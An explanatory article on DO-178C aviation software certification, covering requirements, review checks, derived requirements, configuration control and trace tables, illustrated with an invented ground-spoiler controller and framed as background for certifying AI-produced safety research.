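# Requirements-based testing and traceability in safety-critical software certification, and what they offer for certifying AI-produced safety research

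## What certifying safety-critical software involves

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces or set the dose from an infusion pump. In many industries that depend on it, a regulator has to approve a product before the public may use it. Certification is the regulator's formal finding that a specific product meets the rules that apply to it. For civil aircraft, the regulators include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both judge software mainly by DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

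A developer who follows DO-178C writes requirements, which are checkable statements of what the software must do, before writing the code. The developer then runs requirements-based tests, whose inputs and expected results come from a requirement and not from the code, and records links between requirements, code, tests and results. Engineers call this traceability, and they must be able to follow the links in both directions. For software whose failure would be most dangerous, someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

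### Why examining the finished program is not enough

An engineer can load a wing spar until it breaks and learn a good deal about every other spar of the same design. Metal behaves smoothly, so a spar that holds under 100 tonnes will hold under 99. Programs lack this continuity, so one mistyped comparison can make a program fail on one input after it has handled a million others correctly, with nothing in the earlier results to reveal the error.

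Testing every input is rarely possible. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a rig running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to run them all. Flight software also keeps information from one moment to the next, which multiplies the cases. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, allows exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems with few functions. For complex or integrated systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

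Running the software for a long time and counting its failures does not help much either, at the reliability aviation requires. The target for a catastrophic failure is an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and a thousand test rigs running day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours. Adding a second computer protects against a dead power supply in the first, but not against errors in the program if both computers run the same one.

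The aviation industry responded by taking part of the evidence from how the software was made. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools to aerospace developers, engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the industry agreed instead on activities for finding and removing them. Developers still test the finished program on the type of computer the aircraft will carry, but a passed test counts for more when a record shows which requirement the test came from and which version of the code it ran on.

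Verification checks that an item satisfies its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. If a requirement for a stall warning gives the wrong angle for the wing, and a programmer implements that angle exactly, the code passes verification and only validation could catch the mistake. DO-178C deals mostly with verification. Engineers validate the requirements for the whole system in a separate process, which starts before the software work and continues alongside it.

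### From DO-178 to DO-178C

RTCA, a standards organisation in Washington, publishes the DO-178 series. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12. The FAA dates the first edition to January 1982, although RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. That edition classified software as critical, essential or non-essential. Revision A replaced those names with Levels 1 to 3 in March 1985.

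Revision B, in December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It increased the number of levels and added tables of the objectives that apply at each one (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). An objective is a result that the developer has to show, for example that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. The standard also suggests activities for reaching the objectives, but a developer may propose others, which is why one text has outlasted several generations of programming languages and tools.

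A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on revision C from March 2005 to November 2011, but changed less than that span suggests. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the industry thought revision B had the right balance between effort and confidence, so the committee set out to update it "without raising the bar". Most of the new material went into companion documents. Three supplements adapt the objectives to model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs), and a separate standard, DO-330, covers the tools developers use.

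The committee was also told to write a rationale for every objective, ideally before it debated the main text. According to Pothon, the rationale came too late for that and ended up in a companion volume of supporting information. Holloway and Graydon, two NASA researchers working for the FAA, later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be enough for a given level. They report that committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective belonged to one level and not another. DO-178C is therefore best read as the settled practice of an experienced industry, and anyone who wants to use part of it in another field will have to work out what purpose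 that part serves.

### Its legal standing

The binding rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, not DO-178C. The rule requires, among other things, that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. The FAA revised it in August 2024 (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). The rule sets safety targets for aircraft systems but does not specify how a company should write its software.

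In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a guidance circular numbered AC 20-115D, the FAA recognizes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance for software. A company that chooses to use the circular must follow it in all applicable respects, so it cannot follow only the convenient objectives. EASA gives the standard the same status in Europe through its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A developer may propose a different method, but then has to persuade the authority that it is good enough without an accepted list of objectives to point to.

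Older editions also remain in use. Under the circular, a developer with established DO-178B processes may apply them to new software if, among other conditions, the processes have no known deficiencies and no significant changes, and the developer has already used them on a certified product at the same or a higher software level. The developer may not then claim to have satisfied DO-178C. The FAA (2026) listed a planned successor circular, AC 20-115E, in its June status report and tied it to a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software that an RTCA committee is still writing.

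The authority's approval always applies to a particular product. According to Pothon and Ochem (2025), in *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, a regulator issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness requirements. Software is approved as part of such a design or of a piece of equipment. They add that a technique used successfully on one project may not satisfy the authority on the next, and that the amount of justification required can vary between auditors.

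### How a hazard assessment sets the software level

The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. Before the software work begins, safety engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, identify how each could fail, and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. This classification determines how rare the failure has to be and assigns a software level, from A to E, to any software that could cause it. Level A, the highest, is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Passenger entertainment is at level E because its failure should have no effect on safety.

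In the table, the effects and probabilities come from the FAA and the counts of objectives from Rapita Systems.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
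| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | on the order of 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

The counts agree with the level-by-level reconstruction by Holloway and Graydon. Moving from Level C to Level B adds three objectives on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether engineers can verify the design and code, and one on how much of the code the tests exercise. That makes seven, the difference between 62 and 69. Level A adds two more, a still stricter measure of test coverage and a check on any machine code that does not trace back to the source code. (The totals understate the gap between the top levels, because each step up also requires independent verification for more of the objectives.)

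The step from Level D to Level C is by far the largest, adding 36 objectives. At Level D, the evidence mostly concerns whether the high-level requirements reflect the system requirements and whether the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Level C also requires evidence about the program's detailed requirements, architecture and source code.

The probabilities in the table apply to failure conditions of aircraft systems, where engineers can combine known failure rates of physical parts. For software, engineers have a level and a list of objectives, and nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives produces any particular failure rate. The table therefore doesn't mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The later section "What the safety record and the accidents show" covers the evidence on how well certified software has performed in service.

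Certification under DO-178C also depends on work that the standard does not cover. Holloway and Graydon point out that its conclusion is about safety while its premises are about correctness, and that correctness does not generally imply safety. The conclusion follows only if a separate safety process has assigned the right software level and the system requirements include everything needed for safety. If those requirements are bad, a developer can follow DO-178C faithfully and still correctly implement a bad idea. Holloway and Graydon warn in particular against adopting DO-178C alone in fields where programmers write their own requirements.

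### The life cycle and the evidence it leaves

A stall warning has to alert the pilots before the wing loses lift. Its developer starts by writing five plans, which cover certification, development, verification, configuration management (the control of versions and changes) and quality assurance. The first, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, describes for the authority what the developer intends to do and how that will meet the objectives.

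The developer next uses the requirements of the whole system to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. One might specify the angle of the wing at which the warning must sound for each flap setting, and the delay allowed. Some requirements appear only during development, such as a rule for rejecting an implausible sensor reading. Those that do not trace directly to a higher requirement are called derived requirements, and the developer must pass them to the safety engineers because they may introduce hazards the engineers have not considered.

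In design, the developer divides the program into components and writes low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. In coding, programmers turn these requirements into source code. In integration, the developer compiles the source code, links the pieces and loads the result into the target computer.

Verification accompanies all of these steps. Engineers review the high-level requirements against the system requirements, the low-level requirements against the high-level ones and the code against the low-level ones, and then test the executable program against both sets of requirements. They also check the tests. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of the 71 objectives as verification objectives. Pothon and Ochem note that DO-178C prescribes no particular life cycle. People often draw the sequence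 as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing up the right, but a team may work in short iterations if it can still show the results.

The developer routinely submits only a small part of this material to the authority. DO-178C requires at least three documents: the certification plan, an index that identifies the exact configuration of the software, and a Software Accomplishment Summary that reports what the developer did and where it departed from the plan. The developer keeps the rest and must provide it on request, including the requirements, design description, source code, test cases and procedures, verification results, trace data and problem reports. The FAA may choose not to take part in a project's software review, in which case the developer meets the objectives for dealing with the authority just by producing the data.

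Certification therefore depends heavily on records that the regulator may never read. Holloway and Graydon call this a critical reliance. They also find that although DO-178C expects every record to be complete, among other qualities, none of its objectives directly requires developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

### The same pattern in other industries

Other industries have their own standards, several of them adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The table lists the editions in general use.

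| Field | Standard | Grades, from least to most strict | In common with DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | Risk sets the grade; verification follows each phase |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | Automotive safety integrity levels A to D | Requirements-based tests, with coverage measures that tighten by grade |
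| Railways | EN 50716 (2023), successor to EN 50128 | Basic integrity, then levels 1 to 4 | Traceability; separate roles for author and verifier |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Classes A to C | Possible harm sets the class; traceability from requirements to tests |
| Nuclear power | IEC 60880, second edition (2006) | One grade, for the functions most important to safety | Verification by a team separate from the developers |

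Level A is the strictest grade in aviation, but Class A is the most lenient for medical software. A more important difference is that IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50716 contain tables recommending particular techniques for each grade, whereas DO-178C lists objectives and leaves most of the choice of technique to the developer. All of them call for writing requirements first and verifying the software against them.

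AI safety research seldom begins with a written requirement, and until recently people did the work and other people reviewed it. AI systems now do a growing part of AI research. Anyone who wants to depend on the resulting code, proofs or experiments cannot establish that they are right by examining them alone, a problem aviation engineers know well.

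## How requirements are written, checked and changed

Ground spoilers are panels on the upper surface of an airliner's wings. They rise after touchdown and remove much of the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could lose more lift than the pilots could make up. In an invented and much simplified example, the hazard assessment for a spoiler controller classifies deployment in flight as catastrophic, so the controller's software is Level A.

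### From a system requirement to code

The engineers responsible for the aircraft's systems write the first requirement, SYS-1 in the table below. It allows the spoilers to deploy if the pilots have armed them and at least one sign indicates that the aircraft has landed. Compressed wheel struts are one sign, because the struts carry the aircraft's weight on the ground. A fast-turning wheel is another, because the runway spins the tyres up at touchdown. The engineers then allocate the requirement to software, which means they decide that a program will carry it out.

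The software developer turns SYS-1 into a high-level requirement, HLR-1, which describes the program's inputs and required outputs. During design, the developer writes the low-level requirements, LLR-1 to LLR-4, which describe how the program works internally.

| Label | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-1 | System requirement | The ground spoilers shall deploy when they are armed and either both main wheel struts are compressed or wheel speed exceeds 72 knots. They shall not deploy otherwise. |
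| HLR-1 | High-level requirement | The software shall set the deploy command to ON when the spoilers are armed (A) and either both main wheel struts are compressed (B) or wheel speed exceeds 72 knots (C). It shall set the command to OFF in every other case. |
| LLR-1 | Low-level requirement | Set A to true if the arming lever input reads ARMED, and otherwise to false. |
| LLR-2 | Low-level requirement | Set B to true if the left and right strut switches both read COMPRESSED, and otherwise to false. |
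| LLR-3 | Low-level requirement | If the wheel speed input is valid, set C to true when it is greater than 72 knots, and otherwise to false. |
| LLR-4 | Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, after updating A, B and C, set the deploy command to ON if A is true and at least one of B and C is true, and otherwise to OFF. |
| DRV-1 | Derived low-level requirement | Treat the wheel speed input as invalid if it is missing or outside the range 0 to 250 knots, and set C to false while it is invalid. |

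A programmer could write the logic of LLR-4 in one line, `deploy = A && (B || C);`, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". A real controller would need many more requirements, such as ones for retracting the spoilers and handling a stuck strut switch.

HLR-1 is so simple that a programmer could almost work from it directly. DO-178C allows a single level of requirements in such cases, but that one set has to meet the objectives for both levels. Certification authorities found that some developers were merging the levels without meeting both sets of objectives. These developers no longer recorded which requirements were derived, discovered late in the project that they could not show compliance, and had to repeat work. Large projects, by contrast, may have several tiers of low-level requirements.

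### What reviewers check at each step

Each step down can lose or distort something, so reviewers compare every level with the one above it. The table, which follows Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, gives the least strict software level at which each check is an objective. The check also applies at all stricter levels.

| Check | High-level requirements | Low-level requirements | Source code |
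|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the level above | D | C | C |
| Accurate and consistent | D | C | C |
| Traceable to the level above | D | C | C |
| Verifiable | C | B | B |
| Follows the developer's own written standards | C | C | C |
| Algorithms are accurate | C | C | none |
| Compatible with the target computer | B | B | none |

Compliance is the most basic check. Suppose the sole requirement in a draft of HLR-1 had been that the software shall deploy the spoilers "only if" the conditions hold. A program that never deployed them would meet that requirement, and a reviewer comparing the draft with SYS-1 should notice the problem.

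Consistency means that no two requirements conflict. If LLR-3 lacked the words about a valid input, a faulty reading of 300 knots would make C true under LLR-3 and false under DRV-1. Reviewers also look for ambiguity. A careful reviewer would object to "wheel speed" in HLR-1 because an airliner has many wheels. (The example assumes that another unit supplies a single figure.) DO-178C does not define accuracy as applied to requirements, so Holloway and Graydon had to add an assumption that the people involved have agreed on a definition from another source.

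A requirement is verifiable if someone can tell whether the software meets it. "Deploy promptly after landing" is not verifiable, because two testers could watch the same landing and disagree. Verifiability matters because the requirement also supplies the expected result for each test. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) used a small probability model of a program that had passed both testing and formal verification. When he added evidence that the specification was testable, one measure of how strongly the results supported the program's correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76, where 0 means no support and 1 is the maximum. The model's probabilities are assumed, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not measure it on real projects.

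When reviewers check algorithms, they pay special attention to places where the output jumps. C changes abruptly at 72 knots, so if the measured speed wavered around that figure before the struts compressed, LLR-4 could switch the deploy command on and off 25 times a second. A reviewer would have to ask the system engineers whether the spoiler mechanism could tolerate that.

Reviewers check source code against the software architecture as well as the low-level requirements. Pothon points out that reading the code may not reveal how long a program takes to run or how much memory it needs. Revision B had listed both under source code review, which was reasonable when programmers worked mainly in assembly language.

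### Derived requirements

Neither SYS-1 nor HLR-1 covers a failed wheel speed sensor. The designer still has to decide what the program does in that case, and DRV-1 records the decision to ignore the sensor and rely on the struts.

Another designer might have kept using the last valid reading, which is a common way to handle a brief loss of signal. Suppose the sensor then fails at 140 knots during the take-off run. C stays true for the rest of the flight. Hours later the pilots arm the spoilers for landing, A becomes true, and the spoilers deploy in the air. Each line of the program would correctly implement its low-level requirement, and the designer, who knows about signals but not the whole aircraft, might have had no reason to worry.

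The developer passes derived requirements to the safety engineers so that they can catch hazards of this kind. Even DRV-1 needs their review. It prevents the in-flight deployment, but when the sensor isn't working, the spoilers will wait for both struts to compress, which could lengthen the landing run. The safety engineers can decide whether that is acceptable or whether the aircraft needs a second sensor.

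According to Pothon, revision C changed the definition of a derived requirement to put more weight on what the requirement specifies than on whether it has a link to a higher one. For example, a designer could plausibly link DRV-1 to HLR-1 because both concern wheel speed, but DRV-1 is still derived because it specifies behaviour that HLR-1 does not. Revision C also requires developers to explain why each derived requirement exists, and makes clear that they must pass on those added in design as well as those added earlier. Pothon adds that applying the concept correctly takes an experienced and mature team. If the designer links DRV-1 to HLR-1 and forgets to mark it as derived, the safety engineers may never see it.

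DO-254, the companion standard for airborne electronic hardware, depends even more heavily on the "derived" label. Fulton and Vandermolen explain in *Validation* that under DO-254 engineers validate only the derived requirements, so they mark a requirement as derived to show that it needs validating.

### What it means for a requirement to be fixed

Developers write requirements before the items that must satisfy them, but they can correct the requirements later. The developer approves a set of requirements and stores it as a baseline, a labelled version that later work refers to. After that, anyone who finds a fault in the requirements files a problem report, and the text changes only through a recorded and approved revision.

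Suppose flight tests show the spoilers deploying too late on wet runways, and an engineer proposes lowering the threshold from 72 knots to 60. The threshold comes from SYS-1, so the software team cannot change it alone. The system engineers must agree, and the safety engineers must consider whether a wheel could turn at 60 knots in the air with the spoilers armed. If they approve, the developer uses the trace links to find and revise SYS-1, HLR-1, LLR-3, the code and every test that uses 72. Reviewers repeat the affected checks, and the developer sets a new baseline. The old text stays in the archive with the problem report and the approval.

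When a test fails and the team concludes that the requirement was at fault, the team may change the requirement so that the program passes, but it must do so openly, through the same procedure.

Holloway and Graydon set out what would go wrong without each part of this system:

- Without version labels, nobody could be sure which version of an item a piece of evidence referred to.
- Without baselines, engineers could not trace an item to the exact version of the requirements it came from.
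- Without problem reports, someone might notice a fault and nobody might fix it.
- Without change control and change review, a team would have to go back and repeat each stage in full whenever a defect forced a change.
- Without control of compilers and other tools, a team might be unable to rebuild the same program from the same source code, since two versions of a compiler can produce slightly different results.

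The fourth of these lets a team work in iterations under strict control, because a team that knows exactly what changed can repeat only the work that the change affects. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists change control and change review as separate activities. Roughly, change control prevents and records changes, and change review assesses their effects and decides on them.

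DO-178C has two control categories, one stricter than the other, and the software level determines which items fall into each. For Level C software, DO-178B required less strict control of the design description, which contains the low-level requirements, than of the code written from it. Pothon reports that the committee treated this as an error and corrected it.

The difficult part of making a change is working out what it will affect. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a Boeing study for the FAA, lists inadequate analysis of changes as one of four root causes of requirements problems. In one of its cases, engineers changed a system without properly analysing the effects on connected systems. Such analysis has become harder as aircraft have moved from separate boxes to shared computers, where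 one change or failure can affect many functions.

### The argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C does not spell out why software that meets its objectives should be safe enough to fly. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument, they kept to the wording of the standard, speculated as little as possible, and finished the reconstruction before judging it. FAA specialists commented on drafts. For Level D software the main argument runs as follows:

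1. The high-level requirements faithfully restate, in more detail, what the system requirements ask of the software.
2. The executable program faithfully carries out those high-level requirements.
3. The argument assumes that the allocated system requirements are valid and sufficient for safety, and that a separate safety process receives the derived requirements.
4. Therefore the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

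At Level D, the first premise depends on the three checks marked D in the table of reviews. The second premise depends on five claims: the program complies with the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and conditions, is compatible with the target computer, keeps separated components from interfering with each other, and uses correct and complete data files.

A second argument supports confidence in the first. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Holloway and Graydon first put low-level requirements, which become objectives at Level C, in the main argument, then moved them to this one with the agreement of several DO-178C experts. On this reading, a program can be correct without low-level requirements, but people have less reason to believe that it is. The differences between Level B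 and Level A also all concern confidence, so a Level A developer makes the same basic claim as a Level B developer but has to support it better.

The third step in the list connects the requirements to safety, because meeting a set of requirements ensures safety only if the set includes everything that safety needs. In an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway accepts the common criticism that DO-178C is, strictly, not a safety standard. It omits safety analysis by design because other documents cover it.

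The spoiler controller shows what happens if the assumption fails. Imagine a landing on a flooded runway in a crosswind. The aircraft touches down on one side first, so only one strut compresses and B is false. The tyres skim over the water without spinning up, so C is false as well. The program correctly keeps the spoilers down while the aircraft runs along the runway with little weight on its wheels. Every requirement in the table is satisfied, every review could have passed, and a test of this exact case would pass too, because HLR-1 says the command must be OFF. ("What the safety record and the accidents show" covers accidents in which the requirements were wrong.)

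No objective directly requires the developer to show that the requirements are complete. The glossary's description of configuration management includes a check that items are correct and complete, but the configuration management objectives do not. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to state completeness as an assumption, along with the other qualities DO-178C expects of records, such as being unambiguous and consistent. They suspect that some assessors demand more proof of these qualities than others, which may partly explain why the effort developers report needing to gain approval varies so much.

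The compliance reviews do catch some omissions. If HLR-1 had left out wheel speed, reviewers would see this when comparing it with SYS-1. But if nobody thought of flooded runways when writing SYS-1, reviewers can't find that omission by comparing the two.

The documents give no reasons for many objectives, so Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction has gaps too. At those points they could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient for the level, which restates the claim. They could not say in general why three checks on high-level requirements are enough at Level D when Level B needs seven. The documents do give reasons in some cases, including for the objectives on testing with the target computer and on separating components. Holloway and Graydon thought that if they filled the remaining gaps with guesses, every reader would object to something different.

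They still judge the main argument reasonable, provided its assumption holds. They think whether the supporting evidence is strong enough depends on each project's details, and they see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

### Who validates the system requirements

Rushby divides the case for any system into four claims: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Validation covers the first two claims, and verification covers the other two. He notes that DO-178C deals only with verification.

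For aircraft systems, validation comes under a separate guideline, ARP4754, which the standards body SAE first published in 1996. SAE's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010) covers validating requirements and verifying the design, and SAE has since issued a revision B. Under ARP4754A, validation involves showing that the requirements are correct and complete, a step that DO-178C leaves out. Carson (2018), an engineer at Boeing, defines "correct and complete" in more detail, saying that each requirement should be necessary, feasible and verifiable, and that the set should be sufficient and contain nothing unnecessary.

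The aircraft manufacturer's system and safety engineers do most of this work. A supplier often has to break the manufacturer's requirements down before anyone can allocate them to software, and then does part of the validation too. DeSalvo and Fogarty recommend that the two companies agree explicitly on how to divide the work, because a manufacturer should not assume that the supplier has none to do.

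Engineers at Leonardo Helicopters have described how they validated the fly-by-wire flight controls of the AW609, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Turco, Zanetti and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach for Aircraft Systems Requirements Validation in Compliance with ARP4754*, explain that the team reviewed requirements in groups, one group for each small function of the system, because a missing or duplicated requirement is easier to spot when the whole function is in view. For each group:

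1. One engineer, the originator, prepared the requirements and the reasons for them.
2. An independent reviewer went through them with a checklist agreed with the certification authority.
3. A safety engineer confirmed how critical each requirement was and whether it concerned safety.
4. If a finding affected the requirements or the safety assessment, the team raised a formal change request.

The evidence for each requirement included a checklist review and either a link to a higher-level requirement or, if the requirement was derived, a written reason for it. For the most critical functions, ARP4754 also calls for a third method, which can be analysis, modelling or test. A performance requirement, for example, might need testing by a pilot in a laboratory simulator. If SYS-1 went through this process, an obvious test would be to simulate landings on flooded runways in crosswinds, which could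 reveal the gap that no software review would find.

Turco and colleagues often gave the originator's role to less experienced engineers and kept the experts as reviewers, because the less experienced engineers took less for granted and asked more questions. They also wrote a short reason for every requirement, although ARP4754 makes this mandatory only for derived requirements, and found that the reasons greatly helped later readers. The certification authority approved the process. The paper is more useful as a description of validation than as evidence of its effectiveness, because it does not report how many errors the process caught or missed.

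DeSalvo and Fogarty provide some evidence on which errors get through. They examined eight real cases and questioned ten Boeing specialists, each with more than 20 years in the industry. In one case, a requirement was right for normal operation but did not fully account for related failures. Another gave the wrong time for a handover between two systems. In a third, nobody had specified how certain stored values and inputs should be reset if the equipment powered up in flight. Only one of the four root causes they identified concerned incorrect implementation of correct requirements, and they considered existing processes robust at finding software bugs. They chose the cases because requirements had played a part, so the study shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

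They also concluded that ARP4754A needed better guidance for highly integrated aircraft. Relatedly, Holloway and Graydon question whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate processes as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the rest of the aircraft.

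## How requirements are traced to code and tests

A reviewer can compare a requirement with the code that implements it only if somebody has recorded which code that is. Developers keep this record as trace data, which DO-178C requires for six pairs of items:

- system requirements allocated to software, and high-level requirements
- high-level requirements and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
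- requirements of both levels and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

A test case gives the inputs and the expected result, and a test procedure gives the steps for running test cases on a particular rig. At Level D, the traceability chain skips low-level requirements and source code.

Engineers follow the links forward, from requirements to test results, to find requirements that were never implemented or never tested, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for. A high-level requirement that traces to no system requirement either lacks a link by mistake or is a derived requirement. According to the FAA's guide for its own engineers, reviewers always checked both directions in practice, although DO-178B was unclear about this. DO-178C made two-way tracing explicit and made trace data a separate item that the developer has to produce.

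### A trace table for the spoiler controller

Suppose the code for the spoiler controller looks like this, and a timer elsewhere in the program runs it every 20 milliseconds:

```
1  A = (lever == ARMED);
2  B = (left_strut == COMPRESSED) && (right_strut == COMPRESSED);
3  C = false;
4  if (speed_present && speed >= 0 && speed <= 250)
5      C = (speed > 72);
6  deploy = A && (B || C);
7  if (bench_mode)
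8      deploy = A;
```

Lines 7 and 8 are left over from laboratory testing. The test bench had no wheels or struts, so an engineer added a switch that deployed the spoilers whenever they were armed.

| Comes from | Requirement | Code | Test case | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1 | HLR-1 | lines 1–6, through the low-level requirements | TC-1: simulate a landing with the spoilers armed, then one with them disarmed; expect ON, then OFF | TP-1 | Pass |
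| HLR-1 | LLR-1 | line 1 | TC-2: move the lever to each position; expect A to follow | TP-2 | Pass |
| HLR-1 | LLR-2 | line 2 | TC-3: try all four combinations of the strut switches; expect B to be true in one | TP-2 | Pass |
| HLR-1 | LLR-3 | lines 3–5 | TC-4: arm the spoilers, compress both struts, set 100 knots; expect ON | TP-2 | Pass |
| HLR-1 | LLR-4 | line 6 and the timer | TC-5: try all eight combinations of A, B and C, using 0 and 100 knots for C; expect ON in three | TP-2 | Pass |
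| derived | DRV-1 | lines 3–5 | **none** | **none** | **none** |
| **none** | **none** | lines 7–8 | none | none | none |

An engineer tracing forward through the table finds that DRV-1 has code but no test. The testers may have missed it because they worked down from HLR-1, which has no link to DRV-1. They write TC-6, which arms the spoilers, leaves the struts extended, sends a reading of 300 knots and then disconnects the sensor. The expected command is OFF both before and after the sensor is disconnected. If the program fails the test, the team files a problem report.

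The engineer traces backward from each line of code to the requirement it implements, and finds no requirement for lines 7 and 8. Every test in the table passes despite those lines, because no test turns `bench_mode` on. If a fault turned it on in flight, the spoilers would deploy as soon as the pilots armed them for landing.

DO-178C calls such lines extraneous code, meaning code that does not trace to any system or software requirement. The developer normally deletes them, works out what the deletion affects and repeats the necessary verification. If mechanics needed the switch, the developer could instead write a derived requirement for it, send that requirement to the safety engineers, and verify the code at Level A like the rest. The developer should not link the lines to LLR-4 just because both set the deploy command, since that would fill the empty cell but hide the problem.

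The backward search also depends on how specific the links are. If the developer had linked the four low-level requirements to the whole function instead of to particular lines, the function would have looked fully justified and the search would have missed lines 7 and 8. Structural coverage is a second way to find them, since no requirements-based test runs line 8 ("How tests are derived from requirements and how their coverage is measured").

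### Working out what a change affects

Trace links are also useful after approval, when a company wants to change the software. Under paragraph 9 of the FAA's circular AC 20-115D, a company that modifies software approved under an earlier edition of DO-178 has to carry out a change impact analysis. The analysis determines how extensive the changes are, what they affect, and what verification will show that the software still performs its function and still complies. The company then does that verification and summarizes the analysis in the certification plan or the Software Accomplishment Summary. Before making the change, it also has to review the software's service history and plan how to resolve any safety-related problems.

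In a companion circular, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the FAA advises that the analysis cover, among other things, the software level, tools, processor, configuration data and interfaces, as well as requirements, design and code. It advises developers to consider the items that a change affects, not only the ones that someone edits.

Suppose the supplier stops making the wheel speed unit, and the replacement sends a reading every 100 milliseconds. The controller runs every 20 milliseconds, so it gets no new reading in four runs out of five. Under DRV-1, which nobody has edited, the program now treats the input as missing in those four runs and sets C to false. If the wheels spin up before both struts compress, the deploy command will come on for one run and go off for the next four.

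An engineer who only traced downward from HLR-1 would find LLR-3 but miss DRV-1, which has no requirement above it. An engineer who traces from LLR-3 down to lines 3–5, and then back up from those lines, finds both requirements and the tests to repeat, TC-4 and TC-6. The links show where to look, but the engineer still has to notice that the new unit is too slow.

Some tools mark a link as suspect when the item at one end changes, so that somebody rechecks it. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, compared five open-source tools for tracing requirements and found this feature documented for only two. Their own tool, VNVSPEC, lacks it.

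### A link can exist and still be wrong

The row for LLR-3 in the trace table is complete, but TC-4 doesn't test LLR-3, because the command is ON at any wheel speed when the spoilers are armed and both struts are compressed. If the programmer had typed 27 instead of 72 in line 5, TC-4 would still pass. TC-5 would also pass, because 0 knots is below both figures and 100 is above both. A better test would leave the struts extended and check that the command is OFF at 72 knots and ON at 73.

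A script can find an empty cell in the table, but it would accept TC-4. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the requirement and the test case together and ask whether the test would fail if the code were wrong. (A research paper can have the same fault when it cites an experiment for a claim the experiment did not test, which "What carries over to safety research produced by AI" takes up.)

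Links between levels of requirements can be misleading in the same way. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of drone software built to Level B objectives. The team linked each high-level requirement to its system requirement, then checked the requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found a case in which the drone detected a threat and took no action. One requirement did not specify when to begin an avoidance manoeuvre, and another did not specify which threat to deal with first. A check for missing links could not have found these omissions. The team rewrote both requirements and added two derived requirements.

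Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, measured how often engineers' links are wrong. They examined 2,132 links that engineers on one automotive project had made between stakeholder requirements about fault codes and system requirements. Two researchers independently checked every link against the company's rules, agreed almost perfectly, and resolved their disagreements together. They judged 219 links, about 10%, to be invalid. Such errors can arise when someone picks the wrong requirement, or when a requirement changes and its old link stays in place. The figure comes from a single project and covers only links between requirements, so the rate for links to tests could be quite different.

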